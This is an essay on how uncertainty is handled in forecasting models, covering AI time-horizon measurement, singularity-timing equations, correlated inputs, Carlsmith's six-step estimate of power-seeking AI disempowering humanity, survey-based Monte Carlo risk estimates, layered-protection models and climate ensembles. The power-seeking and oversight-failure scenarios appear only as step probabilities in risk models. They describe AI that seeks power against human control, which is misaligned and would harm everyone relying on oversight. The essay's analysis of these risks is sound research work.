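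The intervals around time horizon estimates often extend a factor of two in each direction, and further for AIs that can do nearly all the tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. That is a range of 3.6 doublings, or 16 months of progress if a doubling takes 4.5 months. A model that uses the latest horizon as a fixed starting point, as the AI 2027 model did, leaves this uncertainty out of its spread.

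Cotra's own forecast shows how easily a range can overlook measurement error. In January 2026 Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted the longest time horizon at the end of the year. The middle 60% of the prediction ran from 15 to 40 hours, a factor of 2.7. If the error in Opus 4.6's horizon is roughly lognormal, the middle 60% of that error alone spans a factor of about 3. By March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

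### Error in the human times

METR computes its intervals as if the human time for each task were exact. It usually has about four people attempt a task and averages the times of those who succeed. For 29% of tasks, it had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate. Barry calculates that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of 3 of the task's true length, and 80% of the expert estimates fall within a factor of 4. Averaging four attempts narrows the factor of 3 to about 1.65.

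Such errors affect the horizon itself as well as its interval. A disproportionate number of the tasks with the longest recorded times are in that group because their recorded times are too long. The horizons of the most capable AIs depend on those tasks, so they are overestimated. To estimate the size of this effect, Barry added extra random error to the human times, measured how far the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to times with no error. This reduced the horizon for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. Barry's rough overall estimate for the best AIs is a 30% reduction, but anything from no reduction to 60% remains possible. Widening the interval around 12 hours would not correct this bias, because the interval would still be centred on too high a value.

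In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (November 2026), the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler went further and carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole analysis, which made the horizons' intervals 14% wider. The increase was modest because independent errors largely cancel over so many tasks. If the new error is independent of the old one, its standard deviation is √(1.14² − 1), or about 0.55, times that of the old error.

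Errors that all the tasks share do not cancel out. If METR's testers are slower than the professionals they represent, every task looks longer than it is and every horizon is too high. ErnestScribbler calculates that a shared error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Resampling tasks can't detect this error because every resample contains it. METR also leaves out people who tried a task and failed, who would presumably have needed longer. Accounting for them raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas Barry's correction lowers them.

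The doubling time is much more robust, and moved by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. An error shared by all the horizons multiplies them by the same number, which shifts the trend up or down without changing its slope. But either change moves a forecast date by a similar amount. Multiplying the horizons by 2.3 adds 1.2 doublings, or about five months at 4.5 months each. Changing the doubling time by 10% moves Lifland's 73 months (for equal doublings and a 10-year horizon) by about seven months. ErnestScribbler couldn't test one bias that might change the doubling time by more. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, its times for long tasks are too short relative to those for short tasks, and the true trend is steeper.

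### Error from the curve

METR's intervals also assume that the S-shaped curve is correct. When Barry replaced Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with perfect ones, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The curve has to start near 100% success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the whole curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Other reasonable curves lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons, which the AI 2027 model used, by up to 100%. In an earlier note on the metric's limitations, METR (2026) points out that a curve with two parameters can't fit both ends separately, so better results on hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon.

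Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the more basic assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs, they replaced log t in the equation with a spline, a smooth curve built from joined pieces, and required only that difficulty never fall as tasks get longer. The fitted curve, which all 26 AIs share, is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. An AI that can do 2-minute tasks therefore needs little more ability to do 30-minute ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold rise.

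Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the extra flexibility was worthwhile by fitting the curves to four fifths of the task families and predicting the results on the remaining fifth, repeating this for each fifth. Two versions of the spline model beat the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy, mostly because they did better on AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of these AIs' horizon estimates moved outside METR's 95% intervals. These intervals cover chance variation in the tasks for a given curve, so changing the curve can easily move an estimate outside them.

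The damage to today's forecasts is limited, because the old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest AIs. But METR's data set has no tasks over about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising in a straight line beyond that. If difficulty levelled off for a stretch, the horizon would shoot up with little new ability, and if it rose steeply, the horizon would stall. Neither happens in any run of a simulation that draws one doubling time from past data and applies it up to a 10-year horizon. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four different models to METR's data about equally well. The models agreed about the past but disagreed strongly about the future.

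### The shape of the tails

When a forecaster states only a middle 80% interval, whoever writes the code chooses the shape of the distribution, and with it how far outside the interval values are likely to fall. For example, a symmetric triangular distribution, a bell curve, and Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which looks like a bell curve with heavier tails, can all be scaled to have the same middle 80% interval. The chance that a value lands more than 1.81 times as far from the centre as the end of that interval is then zero for the triangle, 2% for the bell curve and 6% for the t distribution.

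The choice matters most when a date depends on dividing by an uncertain number. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, show this with the feedback loop between AI and AI research, reduced to a single equation in which AI does all the research:

A′ = c × A^(1 + ε)

In the equation A′ = c × A^(1+ε), A is the quality of AI software, A′ is the rate at which it improves, and c is a constant. ε is positive if the gains from extra research effort outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If ε is positive, the growth rate keeps rising, and A becomes infinite after 1/(ε × g) months, where g is today's monthly growth rate. For example, if A is now doubling every 4.5 months, g is ln 2/4.5, or 0.154 per month, and with an ε of 0.39, A becomes infinite in about 17 months.

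Halving ε doubles the wait, so values of ε just above zero produce very long waits. The wait exceeds t months when ε is between 0 and 1/(g × t). When t is large, this range is narrow, and the probability that ε falls in it is roughly its width times ε's probability density at zero. If that density isn't zero, the chance of waiting longer than t months shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

The mean wait is the area under the curve that plots this chance against t. The area under 1/t grows without limit, because each tenfold increase in t adds the same amount. So the mean is infinite, even though every run with a positive ε ends at a finite date.

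Li and colleagues work through an example using a published 90% interval for the returns to research. The exponent is positive in 74% of draws. Among those, the median wait is 17.3 months, but 15% of the waits are longer than five years and 7.4% are longer than ten. With these numbers, each tenfold extension of the tail adds about 20 months to the mean, so the mean depends on the cutoff set in the code. The median is stable when the cutoff changes, but it rises to about 27 months if we also count the 26% of draws in which A never becomes infinite.

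Actual forecasts concern finite milestones, which removes much of the problem. Nine doublings, a 512-fold improvement, take 40.5 months at a steady 4.5 months each, so any run in which growth accelerates reaches that level sooner. Li and colleagues also prove that A never becomes infinite if there is any fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it. They present their figures as illustrations, not forecasts.

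But the same tail can get into an ordinary timeline model unnoticed. Suppose a milestone is 16 doublings away and the modeller draws the number of doublings per year from a distribution with positive density at zero. The probability that the milestone takes longer than t years then falls only as 1/t for large t, so the date has no finite mean. A lognormal range for the doubling time, such as the AI 2027 model's 2.5 to 9 months, has no such tail. The two choices give very different late dates, even though someone might regard them as equivalent ways to express the same ignorance.

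### How much chance adds

METR's simpler model has no random events, and Li and colleagues' equation gives some idea of what this leaves out. In the random version of their model, improvements arrive at unpredictable times, and faster as A grows. Suppose each improvement doubles A and we know every input exactly, with ε at 0.39. The mean wait is then 19 months, and the middle 90% of waits runs from about 10 to 32 months. If each improvement instead raises A by 5%, the short and long gaps mostly cancel, and the standard deviation falls from 37% of the mean to about 10%.

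Ignorance of the exponent matters far more in this example. Among runs with a positive ε, it alone spreads the middle 90% of waits from 5 months to almost 15 years. Adding chance events to a model like this would barely change the late end of its forecast.

Even when the inputs are known, though, chance leaves some uncertainty about the remaining wait. Li and colleagues prove that this uncertainty stays the same percentage of the wait however close the end is. If each improvement doubles A, someone who expects to wait ten more months still faces a standard deviation of almost four months.

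### Inputs that move together

Even perfect ranges for the separate inputs do not settle the spread, because it also depends on how often the high values coincide. Take a wait that is the product of two factors, such as the number of doublings still needed and the average time per doubling. Let each be lognormal, with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the natural log scale, so that each has a 90% range of a factor of 1.64 either way. The logs add, and the variance of their sum is:

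0.3² + 0.3² + 2 × ρ × 0.3 × 0.3

where ρ is the correlation between the logs. The square root of this is the standard deviation of the log of the wait, and 1.645 of those standard deviations take us from the median to either end of the 90% range.

| Correlation | 90% range, either way | Range if the median is 48 months |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | factor of 1.64 | 29 to 79 months |
| 0 | factor of 2.0 | 24 to 96 months |
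| 0.5 | factor of 2.35 | 20 to 113 months |

With a correlation of −0.5, the product is no more uncertain than either factor alone. The effect of correlation grows with the number of inputs, as it does for the steps of a risk estimate. The product of five such factors has a 90% range of a factor of 3.0 if they are independent and 5.1 if each pair has a correlation of only 0.3. Correlation changes the extreme runs most. Two independent inputs both exceed their 95th percentiles in one run in 400. If their logs follow a joint bell curve with a correlation of 0.5, this happens in about one run in 80.

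Independent inputs are the easiest to program, but there are good reasons to doubt that the inputs to AI timeline models are independent. One is shared measurement error. If METR's longest tasks really take less time than recorded, the newest AIs have further to go than the chart suggests. The recent trend would also be too steep, because older AIs' horizons hardly depend on those tasks. Both errors make the forecast too early, so when the number of doublings is high, the doubling time should be high too. ErnestScribbler's results suggest that the effect on the doubling time is small, but they do not rule it out.

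Inputs are also correlated because a forecaster's general outlook affects many of their estimates. FutureSearch's forecasters, for example, gave longer estimates than Lifland for most of the gaps in the AI 2027 model. If a modeller pools several experts by drawing each input from a randomly chosen one, the runs mix one person's caution with another's optimism. These mixed runs tend to land in the middle, which makes the pooled spread too narrow. Drawing one expert per run and using all of that person's inputs preserves the correlation.

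Ignoring a correlation can also make a spread too wide. In Li and colleagues' equation, ε is the returns to research effort (about 1.40) minus the rate at which ideas get harder to find (about 1.01). Suppose each input follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. If a modeller draws them independently, ε is negative in 18% of runs, and in those runs growth never takes off. But researchers often estimate such numbers from the same data, which may give a much more precise estimate of the difference than of either number alone. With a correlation of 0.8, ε is negative in only 2% of runs, although neither input's range has changed.

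## Risk models that multiply uncertain probabilities

Correlated inputs matter just as much when a model's output is a probability instead of a date. To estimate how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, forecasters often split the path to it into steps, give each step a probability, and multiply these probabilities. Nobody knows the probability of each step precisely, so some forecasters also draw it at random from a distribution. The output is a spread of probabilities, which is harder to interpret than a spread of dates.

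### Six steps to a catastrophe

The best-known model of this kind comes from Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as hacking or scientific research, make plans, and understand what they could gain from having power. Carlsmith estimated how likely such systems are to permanently disempower humanity by 2070:

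| Step | Probability, if the earlier steps happen |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in this way, and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
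| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically worsens humanity's long-term prospects | 95% |

The product is 5.1%. Because each probability is conditional on the steps above it, the multiplication is valid even if the steps depend on one another. But the forecaster has to properly imagine that the earlier steps have happened, which Carlsmith warns is difficult. For example, if AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, many safeguards have failed, so the next step is more likely than it seems today.

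The number of steps can also bias the result. People are reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so each added step tends to lower the product. Carlsmith checked for this by merging the six steps into three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. Carlsmith admits that this check is weak, because someone used to the six-step version will tend to choose numbers that agree with it. Carlsmith also added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that skip one of the steps. But a model with very few steps can hide how many things have to go wrong.

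Multiplying probabilities compounds small errors. If each of the six probabilities were a tenth lower (36% instead of 40%, for example), the product would fall by almost half, to 2.7%. Carlsmith's low and high inputs gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and even the central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on Carlsmith's mood. By May 2022, about a year after the report came out, Carlsmith's overall estimate had risen above 10%. The 65% for the first step looks low today, and raising it to 100% alone would increase the product to 7.9%.

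### Froolow's 5,000 runs

Carlsmith briefly tried drawing the six probabilities at random. Froolow, a health economist, did so much more thoroughly in the essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. Froolow surveyed 42 readers of three websites where people often discuss the dangers of AI, and 14 of the respondents considered themselves at least marginally expert. Froolow based the questions on Carlsmith's steps, but asked respondents to assume that someone had invented artificial general intelligence (AGI), and asked about accidents separately from catastrophes that people cause with AI on purpose.

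The average answers to the six questions were 97.2%, 72.8%, 62.5%, 85.1%, 57.0% and 87.2%, which multiply to 18.7%. Froolow also asked for the overall risk directly, and the average answer was 23.2%.

The simulation gave a very different headline figure, a risk of 1.6%. In each of 5,000 runs, the computer picked a respondent's answer at random, separately for each of the six questions, and multiplied the six answers. Froolow took this method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why humans have seen no sign of aliens. About half of the runs came out below 3%, and Froolow concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is that low.

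The products cluster near zero because a single low answer makes the whole product small, and high answers can't offset it. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% doesn't raise it. Each run has six chances to draw a low answer. About 5% of runs still gave a risk of 50% or more.

The result depends heavily on the most extreme answers. When Froolow dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the result rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

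### Mean and median

A simpler example shows what such a distribution tells us. Suppose each of six steps has a probability of either 0.9 or 0.3, with equal chance, and we draw each step separately. The table shows what to expect from 6,400 runs, and how many catastrophes there would be if each run then ended in catastrophe with the probability it gives:

| Steps at 0.9 | Runs | Risk in each | Catastrophes |
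|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.07% | 0.1 |
| 1 | 600 | 0.2% | 1 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 0.7% | 10 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 2.0% | 39 |
| 4 | 1,500 | 5.9% | 89 |
| 5 | 600 | 17.7% | 106 |
| 6 | 100 | 53.1% | 53 |

The median risk is 2.0%, and about two thirds of the runs have a risk below 3%. But there are 299 catastrophes in 6,400 runs, or 4.7%, and this is the mean of the risks. Someone who doesn't know which run resembles the real world should therefore put the probability of catastrophe at 4.7%. It makes no difference that the event can happen only once, because the law of total probability applies to a single event too:

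P(catastrophe) = E[p]

Here p is the risk in a run and E is the mean over all runs. The riskiest 700 runs, 11% of the total, account for more than half of the catastrophes. The median doesn't depend on how risky those runs are. If catastrophe were certain in all 700, the median would still be 2.0%, but the probability of catastrophe would be 13%.

The mean number of alien civilisations can mislead. Suppose a coin flip decided whether the universe has ten billion other civilisations or none. The average is five billion, but we shouldn't be surprised to see nobody, because half of the possible universes are empty. The chance that we are alone is the share of possible universes that are empty. The equivalent for AI risk is the share of all runs that end in catastrophe, which is the mean risk.

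The mean of Froolow's runs was 9.65%. Calculating it doesn't require a simulation, because the mean of a product of independent draws is the product of their means. When a reader pointed this out, Froolow multiplied the ordinary averages of the survey answers and got 9.74%.

### Averaging the odds

The 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds, not the mean or median probability. Calculating it requires converting each run's probability p to odds of p/(1 − p), multiplying the odds from all n runs, taking the nth root, and converting the result back to a probability. This is a popular way to combine several forecasters' probabilities, and in two large comparisons it was more accurate than their mean or median.

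Several readers objected that Froolow's runs represent possible worlds, for which the ordinary mean is correct. One gave an example with two coins. The first coin is fair, and the second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal chance. You win if both land heads, so your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%. Over many such games, you win 25% of the time, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 9%. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, the game earns you $5 on average, but someone who trusted the 9% would expect to lose $11 and refuse to play.

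Froolow replied that the preference for this average was weak and that the essay was about the whole distribution. This is a reasonable defence of the essay, but not of 1.6% as a probability.

The choice of average also explains the fall from 18.7% to 1.6%. The 18.7% is the product of each question's average, taken as the geometric mean of the odds. Using ordinary means instead gives 9.7%, and then taking the geometric mean of the odds across the finished runs lowers the result to 1.6%. Froolow acknowledged changing the method partway through, to match how other people had been multiplying their estimates. Using the ordinary mean throughout would give the same answer with or without the simulation.

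### What a spread of probabilities can mean

To explain why the distribution matters, Froolow asked readers to imagine buying a house in an area where 10% of houses catch fire each year. A builder says that houses wired by an electrician called Smith have a 50% risk and the others have a 1% risk, which is consistent with the 10% figure if Smith wired about 18% of the houses. The median risk is 1%, but an insurer who couldn't find out who wired each house and based premiums on the median would soon go bankrupt.

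The spread is still useful. It shows that finding out about the wiring is valuable, because Smith's wiring needs replacing and nobody else's is much of a concern. Froolow similarly argued for more research into whether the risk from AI is high or low, since the best response may depend on the answer.

In the house example, though, the two probabilities correspond to a fact someone can check. Without such a fact, we can split one probability in any number of ways. A 10% risk could be an equal chance of 9.9% and 10.1%, an equal chance of 1% and 19%, or a 90% chance of 0.1% and a 10% chance of 99.1%. All three average 10%, and the right split depends on what we imagine finding out. If we imagine finding out whether the catastrophe happens, every probability becomes 0 or 100%. So "the chance that the risk is below 3%" has no definite value until we specify what information the risk is based on.

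Froolow's survey asked for one probability per question, so it did not record how uncertain respondents were about that probability. Suppose one respondent thinks a step has about a 50% chance of happening. Another thinks the step is either almost certain or almost impossible, and has no idea which. Both will answer 50%. The spread of the runs therefore measures how much the respondents disagree, and reveals little about how uncertain each of them is. To read it as a distribution of possible worlds, we would have to assume that each answer is correct in some world, that these worlds are equally likely, and that one person's answer to the third question can be correct alongside anyone else's answer to the fourth.

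### When the steps rise and fall together

The last of these assumptions greatly affects the mean. If a single draw sets all six steps in the example to either 0.9 or 0.3, half of the runs have a risk of 53.1% and the other half 0.07%. The mean is then 26.6%, almost six times the 4.7% from independent draws, although each step still has the same two values with the same chances.

This is an extreme case, but some correlation is likely. If AI is hard to control, several of Carlsmith's later steps become more likely. Picking a new respondent for every question also removes any correlation that comes from a person's general outlook.

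Froolow's survey gives some idea of how large the effect is. When Froolow multiplied each respondent's own six answers and then averaged the results, the mean probability of catastrophe was about 17.3%, compared with 9.65% when the simulation mixed different people's answers. The geometric mean of the odds rose less, from 1.6% to 2.3%. The correlations between answers were mostly small, as Froolow noted, but over six steps they nearly doubled the mean. Froolow thought the effect was neither obviously negligible nor large enough to invalidate the method.

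Keeping each person's answers together makes sense if the answers are correlated because the steps have a common cause. But if they are correlated because some people are pessimistic about everything, it preserves those people's mistake.

In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) shows that dependence can also cause problems in a model with no random draws. Grossi discusses a model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne in which AI destroys humanity only if four layers of protection all fail. The layers are technical barriers to very powerful AI, a ban on developing it, alignment (giving AI goals that don't lead it to destroy us), and oversight (detecting and disabling dangerous AI). If each layer has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

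Grossi argues that 50% is too optimistic for oversight. The best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if that AI is aligned. If half of oversight's 50% chance of success depends on aligned AI, that chance falls to 25% when alignment fails. The overall risk is then 0.5³ × 0.75, or 9.4%, up from 6.25%. If a third of oversight's chance depends on alignment and another third on the ban, the risk is 10.4%.

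The direction of this argument is more convincing than its exact figures. Grossi also assumes that oversight always succeeds if AI is aligned. Since alignment has a 50% chance, those cases would already account for oversight's entire 50% chance of success. Oversight would then never succeed after alignment fails, and the risk would be 12.5%. The multiplication rule is correct, but it is a mistake to use a probability that seems reasonable for oversight in general where the formula requires its probability after everything else has failed.

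### Changing the steps themselves

All of Froolow's runs used the same six steps. Some readers thought this structure mattered more than the inputs, because a model in which many things must go wrong tends to give a low risk. The AI researcher Nate Soares has argued that catastrophe may be the default, and that several things must go right to avoid it. If we apply the six uncertain steps from the table to survival instead of catastrophe, the median chance of survival is 2.0%, so the median risk is 98%.

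One reader also questioned whether all the steps are necessary, since people might, for example, build dangerous AI out of curiosity even without strong incentives. Froolow agreed that the structure was uncertain, but replied that people who preferred a different one should publish it with numbers. A search for models with explicit steps and probabilities had found only Carlsmith's and ten reviews that reused it. When Froolow merged some steps to leave four, very low risks became somewhat less common, but the geometric mean of the odds hardly changed.

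A follow-up essay by Froolow tested a larger change. In Carlsmith's model, the difficulty of making AI safe stays constant over time. In Froolow's version, an AI catastrophe, a solution to alignment, or an unrelated disaster such as nuclear war could come first, and whichever did would prevent the others. The survey's median date for an AI catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and its median date for solving alignment was 2060. If the model uses only these medians, the solution always comes a few years too late. But about a fifth of respondents expected the solution first, and it sometimes did come first when the simulation drew the dates at random.

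Froolow kept the probabilities of the steps fixed at their means, so the sampling method used in the first essay could not affect the comparison. The risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%. Part of that probability moved to other disasters, so the chance of a good outcome rose by less than this risk fell. When AGI arrived in 2070 instead of 2024, the risk roughly halved.

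Froolow doesn't claim that the new model is better than Carlsmith's in every way. The new model treats alignment as a single discovery that removes all the risk, and it assumes that researchers are limited by time, when the real constraint might be money or expertise. But varying the six probabilities in Carlsmith's model would not have revealed this effect.

Adding a step for everything the model leaves out doesn't solve the problem. Grossi considers a fifth layer of protection for all the ways of surviving that nobody has thought of. If it has a 50% chance of failing, the 6.25% risk falls to 3.1%. If it is really four separate layers, each with a 50% chance of failing, the risk falls to 0.4%. We can't choose between these figures because we don't know how many unknown layers there are or how they affect the known ones. Even attempting one layer could weaken another. For example, a ban on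 AI research that eventually fails might leave people with outdated methods for overseeing the AI that someone builds anyway.

### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

Models of AI misuse multiply quantities as well as probabilities. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe nine such models, which the AI safety organisation SaferAI developed with outside experts. Each covers one type of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, and estimates the yearly damage:

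damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself a product of the probabilities of steps such as breaking into a network and moving through it. The team first estimated all these factors for attackers without useful AI, mostly from past data. It then estimated them again for attackers whose AI can solve hacking tests of a given difficulty.

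Nine cybersecurity experts supplied the second set of estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. They gave a best guess for each factor, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between, then discussed their answers and gave new ones. Each expert had to make 50 such estimates to cover ten factors at five levels of difficulty, so the team used an AI, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the other eight scenarios and told it to play five different experts.

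Each run of this simulation takes all its factors from one expert, unlike Froolow's runs. Murray and colleagues mostly report the middle 50% of runs. For the human experts, the mean increase in damage was above the top of this interval, so at least three quarters of the runs were below the mean. As with the six steps, the expected damage depends heavily on a minority of very bad runs, which this interval leaves out.

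The intervals also omit some of the uncertainty that the team did estimate. The team compares the damage in each run with a single average figure for damage without AI, so uncertainty about that figure doesn't widen the intervals. The team also assumes in every run that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't improve in response.

The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human estimates sometimes produced an increase in total damage more than ten times as large. The simulated experts also disagreed with one another less, which may only mean that one AI playing five roles is less diverse than nine people. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions yet.

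In two scenarios, current AI even seemed to reduce the damage. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might get in the way of skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the estimates without AI had. This can lower the mean even if the best guess stays the same. For quantities, the team used a distribution whose mean is:

mean = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

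With a best guess of 100 attackers and limits of 50 and 1,000, the mean is 242. Lowering the upper limit to 150 reduces the mean to 100. An expert who forgets the long upper tail when estimating the number with AI can therefore make AI appear to cut the number of attackers by more than half.

Biological weapons are harder to model because there is less to measure. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which also models biological risk, notes that version 3.2 of Anthropic's safety policy no longer specifies in advance which test results would show that an AI had passed its biological thresholds. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) divides an attack by someone without state backing into four stages: research, procuring materials, building the weapon and deploying it. An AI that helps a novice with one stage will probably help with others, so drawing the four probabilities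 independently would understate the chance that the same person completes every stage.

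## Varying the equations: lessons from climate models

Froolow had to change Carlsmith's equations to find out how the chance of solving alignment first affects the risk. Climate researchers have long had to vary their equations too, because they can't wait until 2100 to check whether a model was right. They use two kinds of ensemble. A perturbed-parameter ensemble runs one model many times with different values for its parameters, as climate researchers call the fixed numbers in the equations. A multi-model ensemble collects results from models built by different groups.

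### One model with altered parameters

In *Uncertainty in predictions of the climate response*, Stainforth, Aina and colleagues (2005) varied six parameters that control clouds and rain in a climate model from Britain's Met Office. One sets how fast ice falls, and another, the entrainment coefficient, sets how readily rising air mixes with the air around it. The model needs these parameters because it divides the atmosphere into cells hundreds of kilometres wide, far too large to represent a single cloud. Experts supplied one or two plausible alternatives to each standard value.

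More than 90,000 volunteers ran the model on their home computers. Each run covered 45 years: 15 to calibrate a simplified ocean, 15 as a control, and 15 with twice as much carbon dioxide in the air. The analysis used 2,578 runs. The largest earlier ensemble from a complex climate model had 53, according to openDemocracy.

Stainforth and colleagues estimated climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if carbon dioxide doubles. They removed duplicate and unstable runs, averaged the runs that differed only in their starting state, and dropped six versions of the model that cooled because of the simplified ocean. This left 408 versions, with sensitivities from 1.9°C to 11.5°C. Most were near 3.4°C, the value for the unaltered model, but 4.2% were above 8°C. The range was more than twice as wide as that across the models in the main international climate assessment of 2001.

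The long upper tail has the same cause as the very late dates in some AI models, which is division by an uncertain number:

sensitivity = F / λ

F is the extra heating from doubled carbon dioxide, about 3.7 watts per square metre, and λ is how much more heat the Earth sheds for each degree it warms. A sensitivity of 3.4°C corresponds to a λ of about 1.09. The sensitivity falls by about 1°C, to 2.3°C, if λ is 0.5 higher, but rises by almost 3°C, to 6.3°C, if λ is 0.5 lower.

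Stainforth and colleagues also tried to predict the combined effect of changing several parameters by adding up how much each change altered λ on its own. The predicted sensitivities were systematically too low, and more than a fifth were off by over two standard errors. Adding up the effects in a table where one input changes at a time, like the one for the three-input AI model, can therefore miss extreme results.

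Stainforth and colleagues declined to read the 4.2% as the probability that sensitivity exceeds 8°C, because the figure depends on which parameters they altered and by how much, and they describe those choices as relatively arbitrary. Leaving out the runs that altered the entrainment coefficient lowers the figure to zero, while leaving out those that altered the threshold at which cloud turns to rain raises it to 4.9%. Observations did not rule out the extreme sensitivities, since even the versions that had them simulated today's climate about as well as other leading models did.

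The experiment did show that a respectable model could produce much more warming than such models had produced before, which is useful to know when choosing an emissions target. But all 408 versions had the same grid, the same simplified ocean and, apart from the six numbers, the same equations, so an error in any of those was in every run.

### Many models from different groups

The equations do vary in the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which research centres around the world run their own climate models under the same scenarios and pool the results. The international climate assessment of 2013 used results from the project's fifth round, CMIP5, and the 2021 assessment used results from CMIP6.

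These models are not a random sample of the ways the climate might work. The project uses the models that the centres have built, and each centre tries to make its model as realistic as it can. Hardly anyone looks for the most extreme model that still fits the evidence, so the models may cover a narrower range than the real uncertainty.

The centres also borrow from one another. Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, grouped models by how similar their simulated patterns of temperature and rainfall were. Models from the same institution largely fell together, as did successive versions of a model and models that shared an atmosphere component. Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013), in *Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there*, found that the newer models matched observations better, but most were still closely tied to their predecessors, and some shared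 ideas and code with other models. Kuma and colleagues (2022), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, write that this dependence grew in CMIP6, partly because many of the runs came from the same model.

A simple formula shows how much dependence matters. Suppose n models have errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The average of the n models is then as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

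n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With 40 models and a correlation of 0.3, this is about 3. Adding more models can never raise it above 1/ρ, or 3.3.

Correlated errors also make the spread too small. The standard deviation across the models is on average about √(1 − ρ) times the size of their actual errors, because the shared part of the error shifts all the models together. A correlation of 0.3 reduces the spread by only 16%, but 0.8 reduces it by more than half. The correlation can't be inferred from the spread alone, since accurate models and models that share a large mistake can have the same spread.

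### How the IPCC treats the model range

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, has had to use such collections to make statements about the real climate. In its fifth assessment, Collins, Knutti and colleagues (2013), in *Long-term Climate Change*, reported that the middle 90% of CMIP5 models projected warming of 2.6°C to 4.8°C over roughly a century under the highest-emissions scenario. They judged the real warming "likely" to fall in that range, which the IPCC defines as a probability of at least 66%, rather than giving it a 90% chance.

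The IPCC downgraded the range because the models leave out some uncertainties and do not all deserve the same confidence. Experts chose the 66% by judgement rather than with a formula. If the real warming follows a bell curve and the range has exactly a 66% chance of containing it, the true standard deviation is 1.7 times that of the models. A real 90% range would then run from about 1.8°C to 5.6°C. The implied widening could be smaller, because "likely" means at least 66%.

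An AI forecaster could easily copy this treatment by publishing the middle 90% of runs and giving that range perhaps a two-thirds chance of containing the true date. But the two-thirds figure came from people who had studied these climate models for years, and nothing suggests that the same adjustment suits a model of AI research. The adjustment also leaves the range itself unchanged, so it doesn't help if the models all err in the same direction.

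That happened in the next round. The sixth assessment's very likely range for climate sensitivity was 2°C to 5°C, but 18% of CMIP6 models were above 5°C, according to Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle hot models*. About a fifth of the models were outside the range, nearly all of them because they were too hot. Widening the spread around the models' average would have left the average too high and put even more probability on extreme warming. CLEX (2021), an Australian centre for research on climate extremes, warned that techniques developed for earlier generations of models could give misleading results with CMIP6.

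Lange (2022) explains in *Too Hot To Be True* that the IPCC stopped treating the models' temperature projections as equally plausible and drew on evidence from ancient climates, observed temperatures, ocean heat content and the physics of individual processes. This evidence gave a best estimate of 3°C for climate sensitivity, which the IPCC used for the first time to assess warming at the end of the century, as PreventionWeb reports. The IPCC also rated the models on how well they reproduced past temperatures and relied on the best ones, according to Climate Foresight's *The “hot model” problem*.

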